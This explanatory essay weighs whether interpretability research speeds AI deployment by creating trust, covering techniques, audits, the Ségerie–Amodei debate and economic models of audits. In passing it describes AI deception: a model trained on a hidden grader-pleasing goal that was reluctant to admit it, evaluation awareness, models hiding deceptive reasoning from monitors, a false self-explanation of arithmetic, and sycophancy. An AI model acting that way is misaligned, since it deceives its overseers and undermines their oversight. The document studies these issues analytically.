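# Does interpretability speed AI deployment by making systems seem trustworthy?

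## What interpretability is and how it could affect deployment

Interpretability research tries to show how an AI model produces its outputs, especially from its internal workings. Deploying a model means making it available for real use, whether by the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff. An engineer who can follow how a model reaches its answers may find faults that ordinary testing misses, and people may be more willing to use a system they feel they understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists better monitoring and control among the field's hoped-for benefits, along with the trust needed to deploy AI in "safety-critical and ethically-sensitive settings".

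Critics see the hoped-for confidence as a problem. They argue that if opacity delays the deployment of powerful models, then research that makes the models seem understood will lead to earlier deployment, even if nobody understands them.

### Why a trained network is opaque

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but a neural network has no such written rules. It computes its outputs through a long series of arithmetic operations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Developers choose the training data and the training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Nobody chooses how the network does this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, repeats a colleague's description of these systems as "grown more than they are built".

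A developer can read every weight in a network without understanding what the network is computing. As the network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, with no labels to show what they represent. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Its correct answers did not reveal its method, but researchers eventually worked out that it used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would.

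A model can also give correct answers for bad reasons. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk, probably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed urgent care could have denied asthma patients the treatment that made their low scores accurate.

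### Four techniques

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output produced after the fact. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. With LIME, a widely used method, an analyst makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results:

$$\text{score} \approx b + w_1 \times \text{debt ratio} + w_2 \times \text{late payments} + \dots$$

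The largest weights in the formula serve as the explanation, for example that the debt ratio counted most against this applicant. The analyst doesn't need to examine the model's internals, but the formula holds only for applications close to this one. For images, saliency maps similarly highlight the regions that most affect the output. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

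A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept or state. To test whether a model's activations distinguish French from English, a researcher could feed it a thousand sentences in each language, record the activations $a$ at one layer, and fit weights $w$ so that $w \cdot a$ is high for French and low for English. If the probe also works on new sentences, that layer contains information about the language. This does not show that the model uses the information, because a probe detects only a correlation.

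A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search without a list. They answer a problem that researchers call superposition: a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them,

$$a \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

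with nearly all the $f_i$ at zero for any given input. Researchers then check which texts switch on each entry, or feature, and name it accordingly. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. One stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned it up, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million a thin sample. The tool's standing is also less settled than it was. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, though Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still reports new work on the autoencoders.

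Tracing follows a model's computation step by step. Researchers build what *Circuit Tracing* (2025) calls a "replacement model", which swaps hard-to-read parts of the network for more readable ones trained to imitate them. They then map which features activate which others. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the standard example. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the middle step to reach its answer.

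The same research shows why it matters where an explanation comes from. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two computations in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which was a fluent but wrong post-hoc explanation. In 2025, tracing captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and understanding that fraction took hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words.

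Sparse autoencoders and tracing belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch in which researchers try to identify the concepts and computations inside a network. These methods, like probes, provide white-box evidence, which comes from a network's activations or weights rather than its visible behaviour.

The word "interpretability" covers all of this, which has caused trouble for years. Lipton reviewed earlier papers and found that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, which gave their claims a "quasi-scientific character". Some meant that a person could understand how the model works, and others meant that the model came with explanations after the fact. Lipton asked anyone claiming interpretability to define it first. He also raised an early form of the present worry, that a developer who tunes explanations until people like them may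 end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

### One decision or a whole model

Explaining why a bank refused a loan requires different evidence from determining whether a model deceives people.

The question of why a model denied a loan concerns one input and one output. The applicant wants an answer to strengthen the next application or to contest a decision based on false information. A bank regulator wants to know that the bank can give such answers and that its reasons are lawful. A post-hoc explanation may be enough if it is faithful to what the model did.

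The question of whether a model is deceptive concerns every input it might meet, including those nobody has tried. Explaining many individual decisions does not settle it, because testing may have missed the decision that matters. Asking the model is not much help either. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Behavioural tests are also weakened by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in use.

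White-box evidence could help here. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of catering to the known biases of the automated graders used in training. The model was reluctant to admit the goal when asked, but interpretability tools found features connected with it. However, the researchers had planted the goal, so they knew there was something to find. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not know whether it has a hidden goal, and a search that finds nothing may mean that there is none or that the tools missed it.

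So a technique can succeed at one task and be useless for the other. For example, a lender's ranked list of reasons doesn't help detect deception, and an applicant can't use a map of features for deceit to decide which debt to pay off.

### Assurance, and who can stop a deployment

Most people who must make decisions about a model will never see its activations. They see assurance, which is evidence from testing, audit or certification offered as a reason to rely on a system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and says that organisations may hold back from using AI without it.

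An audit is the more demanding kind. A qualified party examines an organisation's systems, records and claims and reports whether they are accurate or meet a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for the most advanced developers. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would lead to wider adoption, and that outside testing has already exposed faults that developers fixed before release. An audit can therefore make a deployment both faster and safer.

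A system card is the developer's own document about a model's capabilities, risks, tests and release decision. System cards have grown long. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) that the card for Claude Fable 5.1 ran past 200 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section of white-box analyses, but it also reports tests of biological knowledge, hacking skill, honesty and much else. Interpretability may therefore contribute little to any reassurance a reader takes from the card.

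Several parties can hold up a deployment. The developer can decline to release a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners. It mainly cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a better understanding of the model's internals would not obviously have changed the decision. A government can also intervene. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after an export-control directive from the US Department of Commerce, and restored access on 1 July. A corporate buyer can refuse to sign. The trade association techUK points out in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that most organisations buy AI rather than build it, which makes procurement an important checkpoint, and that investors and insurers have begun to ask for assurance evidence too. Finally,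 users can choose not to use the system.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Assurance is supposed to produce warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is. Perceived trustworthiness is how reliable the system looks to the person deciding. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how students and staff see two chatbots, explains that people judge from cues. Cues such as explanations and certificates can make a system look more or less reliable than it is.

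*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) offers a causal test: trust is warranted if changing the model's actual reliability would change the trust. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. That trust is unwarranted, because the user would still trust the model if someone made its predictions much worse and left the interface alone. This is true even if the model happens to be good, as it may be in a well-funded product that also has a good interface. The test suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the model worse, and measure their trust again.

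An explanation can give people good reason to trust a model more, even when the model has not improved. Jacovi and Miller imagine a credit model that is right only half the time, and an explanation that reveals its errors fall mostly on certain groups of applicants. A loan officer who learns this can justifiably trust the model more for other applicants. Too much trust leads to overreliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) notes that too little trust is also a problem, because it deprives people of systems that would have served them, and in medicine this can itself do harm.

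### The claim in four links

The charge that interpretability speeds deployment by making systems seem trustworthy packs together four claims, and each can fail separately.

1. Opacity is a binding barrier: it would in fact stop a deployment if nothing removed it.
2. Interpretability removes that barrier.
3. The trust that people gain exceeds what the evidence warrants.
4. The faster deployment does more harm than the problems caught along the way would have done.

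Amodei gives mortgage assessment as an example of a field where opacity prevents deployment. He says the law there requires explainable decisions, which makes opacity "literally a legal blocker". But a bank may also hold back because the model costs too much or makes too many mistakes, and then explaining the model would not lead the bank to deploy it. Opacity is also not the barrier where people already use a system that nobody can explain.

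A developer may overcome even a real barrier to deployment without interpretability, for example if a buyer accepts a good track record or a promise of compensation. Interpretability may also fail to provide what is required, as when a regulator wants a reason for each refusal and the developer has only a catalogue of features. It can even strengthen a barrier, since a probe that detects signs of deception gives a developer a reason to delay deployment.

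If people trust a model more because good evidence shows it to be reliable, deployment speeds up for a good reason. People can still use a reliable model to do harm, but that is an objection to releasing powerful models at all. The charge that interpretability creates a false appearance of trustworthiness holds only if people rely on a system more than they should. Critics use the term "safety-washing" when a developer presents work as a safety gain although its main effect is to make the company or product look safe.

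Whether interpretability reduces total harm depends on how much it increases a model's use and how much it cuts the harm per use. Suppose it raises use by 20 per cent. Total harm falls if the tools cut the expected harm per use by more than a sixth, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If they cut it by a tenth, total harm rises by 8 per cent, and someone has to weigh that against the benefits of the extra use. This calculation works for frequent, modest harms such as wrongly refused loans, but it works badly for a rare catastrophe, where the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the tools catch one particular flaw before release and whether the developer would have released the model without them.

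## The arguments that interpretability speeds deployment, and the replies

Many advocates of interpretability agree with its critics that the research will speed AI deployment, but they see this as a benefit. The dispute mixes up three claims about how this would happen.

One argument is that interpretability speeds deployment through true assurance: the tools show that a system is reliable, which removes a good reason to hold back. Another is that it does so through false assurance, because the tools seem to show more than they do. A third is that safety research makes building powerful AI look legitimate, whatever any particular tool shows. Better tools would provide more true assurance and less false assurance, but they would not make building powerful AI look less legitimate and might make it look more so. A reply to one of these arguments may therefore leave the others unanswered.

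### Faster deployment as a benefit

Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, because developers can't fully limit a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could do a lot of harm. If developers could see inside the model, they could bound its possible errors, which would open up those uses. The essay's mortgage example is the extreme case, because opacity would rule out a model however few mistakes it made.

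Amodei says that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explained decisions, and he tells competitors who dislike this to invest more in interpretability. The hope is that commercial competition will fund safety research. But this also means the head of a leading AI company expects interpretability to help sell models, which is much of what the critics allege. His essay isn't evidence of how buyers behave, since he names no customer who held back because a model lacked interpretability.

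The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy group, makes the case in terms of national power. In a 2025 memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, it warns that policymakers may soon have to either deploy powerful systems that nobody understands or slow down and fall behind. It argues that interpretability would help them avoid this choice by letting the government use AI in high-stakes work with "justified confidence".

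FAS cites the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI as evidence that opacity holds deployment back. The commission warned that leaders will not adopt, and Congress will not fund, systems that "routinely do not work as designed" or that are unpredictable in seriously harmful ways. This warning is about unreliable systems, but FAS extends it to systems that people perceive as unreliable, and then to opaque ones. An opaque system may work very well, so the warning is only weak evidence that opacity is what holds deployment back.

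One of the memo's proposals would create a new barrier for opaque systems. FAS wants federal agencies to prefer interpretable systems, for example by counting poor understanding of a system's inner workings against it when they compare products. Agencies would then buy interpretable systems sooner and opaque ones later, if at all. FAS admits that ranking systems by interpretability is hard, so until someone works out how, agencies might reward whichever vendor makes the most persuasive claims about interpretability.

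Some critics object to interpretability because they expect it to improve AI products. In *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* (2025), a software engineer from outside the field expects it to make models more reliable as developers fix embarrassing mistakes. The better products would bring more investment and revenue to companies racing towards superintelligence. The engineer would welcome interpretability tools as a way to get more out of the models of 2025 if those companies planned to stop there, but none of them does.

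The engineer cites reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a precedent. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that score well. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, did much of the early work on it. It was then used to train ChatGPT, whose success set off a race between the big technology companies. Defenders of the research reply that training on good example conversations works nearly as well, and that ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was so easy to talk to. If they are right, the race would have started at about the same time without RLHF, but there is no way to test this.

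None of this involves misplaced trust, since a customer who pays for a model because it makes fewer mistakes has judged it correctly. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) suggests that interpretability has come to dominate alignment research because even partly understanding how a network works can help companies make their models more capable, much as the technology for landing rockets on the moon was also useful for aiming missiles. On this account, the research would speed up AI even if customers and regulators knew nothing about it.

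### False assurance

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) gives one of the fullest arguments that interpretability makes systems look safer than they are. Ségerie, who teaches AI safety, argues that the research gives people a false sense of control. He describes spending five hours studying how small language models continue a repeated pattern, which left him with a strong feeling of understanding but nothing like a guarantee.

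Results in the field are also hard to check. Ségerie cites research showing that most saliency maps are misleading. He also thinks people judge the field's work generously. In 2023 researchers found effective attacks on leading chatbots without interpreting their internals, and Ségerie suspects that AI safety researchers would have been extremely excited by the same result if it had come from interpretability.

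Outsiders are in a worse position, because a journalist or legislator who reads that a company has traced the circuits in its model can't check the claim without a lot of technical training. The researchers themselves may believe in good faith that they understand more than they do. A commenter on Ségerie's essay wrote that spreading the perception of safety is much easier than making systems safe.

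At least one company has tried to persuade lawmakers that AI systems are now understood. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords inquiry into large language models that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues, several of whom work for AI companies, call this claim false and describe it as using modest progress to lobby against regulation. They ask researchers to present results carefully, and warn that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. They don't report that the firm's claim changed any rule.

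The same interpretability result can give true or false assurance, depending on how people read it. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a dangerous hidden flaw, and a scan of their internals finds half of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. The scan clears 95 models, 5 of which are flawed, so a cleared model has about a 5.3 per cent chance of being flawed, down from 10 per cent before the scan. A developer would be right to become somewhat more willing to release a cleared model, but would be making a serious mistake to assume it is safe.

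The value of a clean scan also depends on what developers do with the models that fail. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* raises the worry that developers will keep rejecting models with visible faults until they are left with models whose faults they can't see. Suppose the developers of the five failed models retrain them without removing the flaw, and scan again until they pass. All hundred models then pass, including ten flawed ones, so the public can't use a clean scan to tell which models are flawed. Ségerie quotes a related point from Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, that an audit helps directly only if developers understand a mistake well enough to fix it.

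People who build the tools give similar warnings. Tom McGrath of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, warns that an audit needs a stronger guarantee than a clean result can give. ZURB's *You can see inside the model now. You still can't trust it* (2026), an article about a new tool called the J-lens, reports his warning.

Ordinary tests can mislead people too. *Safety Washing* (2026), a paper on language models in settings such as healthcare and law, uses the term for current evaluations that systematically overestimate how safe a model is. This sense is broader than the critics' because it doesn't require anyone to want to look good. If the paper is right, a regulator who knew nothing about interpretability would still get false assurance from behavioural tests.

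That is awkward for Ségerie, because he prefers behavioural tests to interpretability. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that if interpretability became easier, people might expect companies to interpret a system before deploying it, as part of due diligence. Ségerie replied "Evals, evals, evals", meaning evaluations of what a model can and will do. He noted that a paper listing 50 recommended practices for leading AI developers did not mention interpretability.

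The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that good safety evaluations will probably need interpretability, which could matter a great deal if governments come to rely on evaluations. Ségerie hoped that overseers could catch a deceptive model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Hubinger objected that a model need not write out its deception legibly, and that training it not to write out deception might only make it better at hiding. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar argument, citing ChatGPT's excessive flattery, which OpenAI's tests missed before release, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability.

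Hubinger gives evaluators a good reason to look inside models. But readers of the evaluation can still trust a clean result too much, and they may be more inclined to if they know the evaluators looked inside the model.

### Lending legitimacy

Ségerie writes that perhaps his main problem with interpretability is that it reinforces the idea that "we must build powerful, dangerous AIs, and then align them". He would rather not build them, and he doesn't think understanding them would be enough, since people know exactly how atomic bombs work and the bombs are still dangerous. He also feels that some safety research exists to legitimise the big laboratories' work on making AI more capable, and quotes a complaint that many alignment researchers mainly want to make their field "seem legit". He offers this as an impression, says it isn't entirely specific to interpretability, and warns at the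 start of the essay that he has erred towards claims that are too strong.

In August 2023 Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early. He judged it more useful to companies like Anthropic as safety-washing than as a way to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Part of his reasoning was that institutions have a strong incentive to use discoveries that make models more capable, but little incentive to submit to monitoring and control. His comparison doesn't imply that the safety-washing achieved much, because if the research had not yet reduced existential risk at all, he would be right even if it had only slightly improved a company's image.

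In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the host said a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission marketing, and asked for specific examples of how the company's products and strategy reflected that mission. Amodei's first example was mechanistic interpretability. He said it had "no commercial value" for the first four years or so, and that such value was only then starting to appear in the distance. Anthropic had kept a team on it anyway, he said, despite fierce competition, because it believed that understanding these models was a public good, and it had published all the work so that others could benefit.

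Amodei's account of Anthropic funding interpretability when it had no commercial value counts against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic took up the research to sell models. A company looking for quick sales would have spent the money elsewhere. But Amodei told this story to show that Anthropic deserves trust, and it serves that purpose well because the research earned nothing. So research with no commercial value, in his sense, can still help a company's reputation. Within months, he promised in an essay to use interpretability for commercial advantage, which made the research a weaker example of sacrifice from then on.

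The essay also opens with the kind of narrative Ségerie objects to. Amodei writes that the progress of AI is inexorable: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Much of the disagreement about interpretability is about whether a slowdown is possible. Someone who agrees with Amodei will see little harm in making AI development look legitimate, because they expect it to continue anyway. Ségerie thinks people can slow it down, so he sees more harm in anything that weakens their will to do so.

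The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in a reply under Ségerie's essay. Ségerie says he wants AI that is safe by design, and Ngo thinks the way to get that is to understand what goes on inside neural networks. Ngo also thinks it is wrong to demand a list of uses from basic science, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. And he strongly opposes arguments that people shouldn't do useful work because it will encourage others to do bad things. He says such arguments can be correct in theory, but in practice the perfect is often the enemy of the good.

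Ségerie answered that somebody still has to weigh the good against the bad. Another commenter argued that many facts about a network's insides may have no bearing on safety, just as a theory of how superconductors work would not by itself produce one that a factory could make cheaply. Ngo argues persuasively that research can have value nobody foresees. But that doesn't answer the claim about legitimacy, which could hold even if interpretability succeeds as a science.

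A researcher at Google DeepMind replied that Ségerie's objections seem to apply to any attempt to build aligned models. The researcher wrote that if Ségerie wanted a very long pause in AI progress, he should have argued against alignment research in general. Ségerie conceded much of this. He did think most alignment work was less important than governance work, and he had picked interpretability as a comparatively narrow target. A pause was his secondary goal, in case alignment research made no significant progress. He has since become more hopeful about interpretability techniques, but not about the priority the field gives them.

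The argument from legitimacy is therefore mostly about safety research at AI companies. Interpretability is its natural example because it attracts so many people. Ségerie reports that in 2023, 14 of 16 final projects at one AI safety training programme were about interpretability.

### How interpretability could slow deployment

Amodei points out that opacity also hides the evidence that would persuade people to act against a dangerous model. Nobody can "catch the models red-handed" in deceitful thoughts, so the case that they are dangerous rests on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. At the CFR event he was not optimistic that talks with China would slow either side down, but he thought strong evidence of an imminent threat from AI acting on its own might make more cooperation possible. Interpretability is one way to get such evidence.

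Amodei would even delay AI to give interpretability research more time. In April 2025 he expected reliable scans of a model's internals within five to ten years, but thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If export controls on chips gave democracies a lead of a year or two, he would use part of it to strengthen interpretability before going on to truly powerful AI. But he thinks any slowdown would be essentially impossible if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time.

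A related item on Nanda's list of possible benefits is that examples of models that seem aligned but are deceptive could help the field agree to slow down. Ségerie calls this a good theory but doubts that it needs interpretability. He wrote in 2023 that if Google DeepMind announced it had found deception in a model, the company would most likely have found it with ordinary prompts.

Ségerie also quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah on what an audit can achieve in the worst case. A model that passes the audit would have been fine without it. If the audit finds that the model would kill everyone, the developer holds it back and someone else destroys the world. In the example of the hundred models, the first scan catches five dangerous ones. If rivals release something equally dangerous in four of those five cases, the scan makes a difference in only one.

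This argument assumes rivals lack the tool or ignore what it finds. A developer who publishes a flaw gives rivals and their governments a reason to check the rivals' models for it. The argument is also weaker for everyday harms, because a bank that drops a faulty credit model protects its own applicants whatever other banks do.

Shah's point can also be used against the critics. If someone will always deploy anyway, little is holding deployment back, so interpretability can't speed it up by removing an obstacle. Critics can answer this only by distinguishing companies from governments. One company's restraint may achieve nothing where a law would work, and in that case the research does harm when legislators conclude from it that they don't need the law. The Andreessen Horowitz episode therefore matters more to the critics' case than anything a company tells its customers.

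In February 2026 Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a founder of mechanistic interpretability, called it "crazy" to use these models in high-stakes situations without understanding them. He was arguing for more understanding, but his remark suggests that people already use the models this way. Ten months earlier Amodei had written that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes uses. They can both be right about different uses, but where people already use models they don't understand, opacity has not prevented deployment.

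## Economic models of explanation, audit and adoption

If people would have deployed a set of AI models anyway, an audit that never rejects a sound model can only help, because at worst it misses a flaw. But if they would have held back, the same audit may lead them to deploy a flawed model. A short calculation shows how much the audit's effect depends on what people would have done without it, and economists have published more elaborate models of the same effects.

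### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. As in the earlier example of a scan, 10 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and nobody can tell which. A sound model is worth 1 to the buyer who deploys it, and a flawed one costs the buyer 19. If $p$ is the chance that a model is flawed, deployment pays when

$$(1-p)\times 1 > 19p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 5\%.$$

In this case, opacity prevents deployment. Without an audit, the chance that a model is flawed is 10 per cent, so buyers deploy none and the net value is zero. They are right to hold back, because deploying all 100 models would bring gains of 90 and losses of 190.

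Now suppose an auditor examines every model and catches 60 per cent of the flawed ones, with no false alarms. The audit stops 6 flawed models and lets through 94, of which 4 (4.3 per cent) are flawed. Buyers therefore deploy all 94, for a net value of 90 − 4 × 19 = +14. The audit has sped up deployment and benefited buyers, even though the number of flawed models in use has risen from zero to four.

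Suppose instead that the audit catches only 20 per cent of the flaws, but buyers believe it catches 60 per cent. It lets through 98 models, of which 8 are flawed. The true chance of a flaw is 8.2 per cent, but buyers think it is 4.3 per cent and deploy all 98, for a net value of 90 − 8 × 19 = −62. Buyers who knew how weak the audit was would have deployed none of them, so the whole loss comes from the mistaken belief. Someone who saw all the results might notice that 98 models had passed when a 60 per cent audit should have passed 94, but a buyer choosing a single model would not have that clue.

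Two changes to the assumptions change the conclusion. First, suppose buyers would have deployed all 100 models without an audit, perhaps because they never thought about hidden flaws. The starting point is −100 rather than zero. The weak audit removes 2 flawed models and raises the total to −62, an improvement of 38. The buyers' mistaken belief does no further damage because it doesn't lead them to deploy any more models.

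Second, suppose a flaw also harms people who had no say in the purchase, so that each flawed model causes losses of 40, of which the buyer bears 19. Buyers still consider only their own losses, so they deploy the 94 models that pass the accurate audit. The audit then does harm even though nobody overestimates it, because the net value to society is 90 − 4 × 40 = −70.

| Audit | Would buyers deploy without it? | Models deployed | Flawed | Net value without audit | Net value with audit |
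|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, and buyers know it | No | 94 | 4 | 0 | +14 |
| Catches 20%, but buyers believe 60% | No | 98 | 8 | 0 | −62 |
| Catches 20% | Yes | 98 | 8 | −100 | −62 |
| Catches 60%, but a flaw costs society 40 | No | 94 | 4 | 0 | −70 |

If the audit catches a fraction $d$ of the flaws, the net value to buyers is $90 - 190(1-d)$, which is positive once $d$ exceeds about 53 per cent. Buyers who know the audit's accuracy start to deploy at that same point, so it can't make them worse off on average if they bear all the harm themselves. When a flaw does 40 of harm to society as a whole, the net value to society is $90 - 400(1-d)$, which is positive only when $d$ exceeds 77.5 per cent. An audit with accuracy between these two figures therefore persuades buyers to deploy even though deployment does society more harm than good. If the law made buyers liable for the full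 40, they would deploy only when the chance of a flaw was below 2.4 per cent, and the 60 per cent audit would no longer persuade them.

Whether an audit does good or harm depends on whether the barrier is actually holding back adoption, how accurate the audit is, how accurate buyers believe it is, and who bears the harm. Researchers can measure how many planted flaws a tool detects, but that number alone isn't enough to determine whether an audit does good or harm.

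### Regulating a model through its explanation

The example treats the audit's accuracy as fixed, but a regulator can often choose what an audit covers. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study a regulator who oversees a lender but can't understand the lender's whole credit-scoring model. The lender wants to predict accurately who will repay. The regulator wants that too, but also has another goal, such as similar scores for different racial groups.

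The regulator can either allow only models simple enough to understand completely, or allow any model and set conditions on a simple explanation of it. The explanation is a weighted sum of some of the variables, like LIME's but fitted to the scores of all applicants, and the regulator dictates the weights. The lender then follows the regulator's wishes on those variables and its own on everything else.

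In one of the paper's examples, a company lets a manager score job applicants with an algorithm, and checks only how the scores depend on having a college degree. The manager can still penalise gaps in an applicant's CV. If women have more of these gaps, the scores may disadvantage them, and the company's explanation won't reveal it.

Write $f$ for the scores the lender would ideally use, $f^P$ for the scores the regulator would ideally want, and $x$ for the few variables in the explanation, with weights $\beta$. When the two want different scores for the same population, Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with complex models and explanations than with simple models if

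$$\min_{\beta}\, \mathrm{E}\big[(f - f^P - x'\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\, \mathrm{E}\big[(f^P - x'\beta)^2\big].$$

The left side measures the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the explanation fails to capture. The right side measures the regulator's loss from requiring the scores themselves to be simple. A ban on complex models therefore makes sense when the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or when a simple model would do nearly as well.

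The explanation should therefore use the variables that best reveal the disagreement. Most available tools instead use the variables that best summarise the model's average behaviour. If the regulator is worried about race, the useful variables are those that differ most between racial groups, even if they have little effect on the typical score.

The researchers tried this on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables each, holding back a fifth of the files for testing. They simulated a lender that approved anyone with at least an 85 per cent predicted chance of repaying. With no constraint, the approval rate under the lender's model was 4.5 percentage points higher for non-minority applicants than for minority applicants. A simple model with five variables cut the gap to 1.8 points but was considerably worse at predicting repayment. When the lender kept its complex model and the regulator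 set conditions on a general-purpose explanation, the gap fell to 0.9 points. An explanation aimed at racial differences brought the gap close to zero, and the constrained model still predicted repayment better than the simple one.

This is good evidence that explanations can justify the use of complex models. A regulator who would otherwise require simple models can allow complex ones, and both regulator and lender prefer the result. But the regulator in the study knows what it disagrees with the lender about, and the explanation accurately summarizes the actual model. If the model has a flaw that neither of them suspects, nobody will think to choose the variables that would expose it. The study also compares ways of scoring borrowers and doesn't measure whether explanations lead more lenders to adopt AI.

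### Explanations as a selling point

Customers may also value an explanation for its own sake. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two firms that sell competing AI products, such as automated lending. Customer $j$ gets from firm $i$ a benefit of

$$u_{ij} = \theta_j q_i - p_i - t(1-\xi_i)\,|x_j - e_i|,$$

leaving out a constant. Here $q$ is the product's quality, $p$ its price and $\theta$ how much the customer cares about quality. The last term is the cost of a poor explanation. It grows with the distance between the kind of explanation that would suit the customer, $x$, and the kind the firm offers, $e$. It shrinks as the level of explanation $\xi$ rises from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A firm with a low level might explain a refused loan by two of the eight factors behind it, and a firm with a high level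 by six.

Explanations cost the firms nothing in this model, and customers always prefer more. Even so, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a law requiring full explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off. If the firms explain their decisions in different ways, each attracts the customers its method suits and can charge them a little more. Full explanations satisfy every customer equally well, so the firms lose this advantage and compete on price. Under some conditions they lose money and leave the market, and customers are left with no product.

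The paper's title suggests a stronger case against regulation than its results support. Mandatory explanations generally leave society at least as well off as optional ones, provided the policymaker picks the right level of explanation. A mandate adds nothing when customers care little about explanations, and it does harm when it requires full explanation where a partial one would have been better. Without regulation, firms with different methods withhold some information even though sharing it would cost them nothing.

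One result resembles the critics' suspicion that explanations can substitute for a better product. When the two firms use the same method and explanations are optional, only the higher-quality firm offers them. As the policymaker raises the level of explanation, that firm lowers its quality, and both firms earn more. When the firms use different methods, the higher-quality firm instead improves its product if it offers thorough explanations. In both cases customers can see exactly how good each product is, so the explanations don't mislead anyone.

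The model can't show whether explanations speed adoption, because every customer buys from one of the two firms regardless of what the firms explain. Explanations in the model also don't reveal any faults. The model does support Amodei's expectation that interpretability could give a company a commercial advantage, since a firm can profit from explanations that don't make its product more reliable.

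### What a paid certifier reveals

Buyers who can't judge a product may rely on a certifier, often one paid by the seller. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) analyses markets where sellers know the quality of their products, buyers don't, and a single certifier can find out and choose how much to reveal. Lizzeri shows that, in a class of such markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard. It can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

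Sellers can be willing to pay for a certificate even when buyers learn nothing from it. Suppose products are worth between 0 and 100 to buyers, spread evenly, and the certifier passes all of them. A certified product then sells for the average value, 50. If buyers assume that any seller without a certificate is hiding the worst possible product, an uncertified product sells for nothing. Every seller, including those with excellent products, will therefore pay up to 50 for a certificate.

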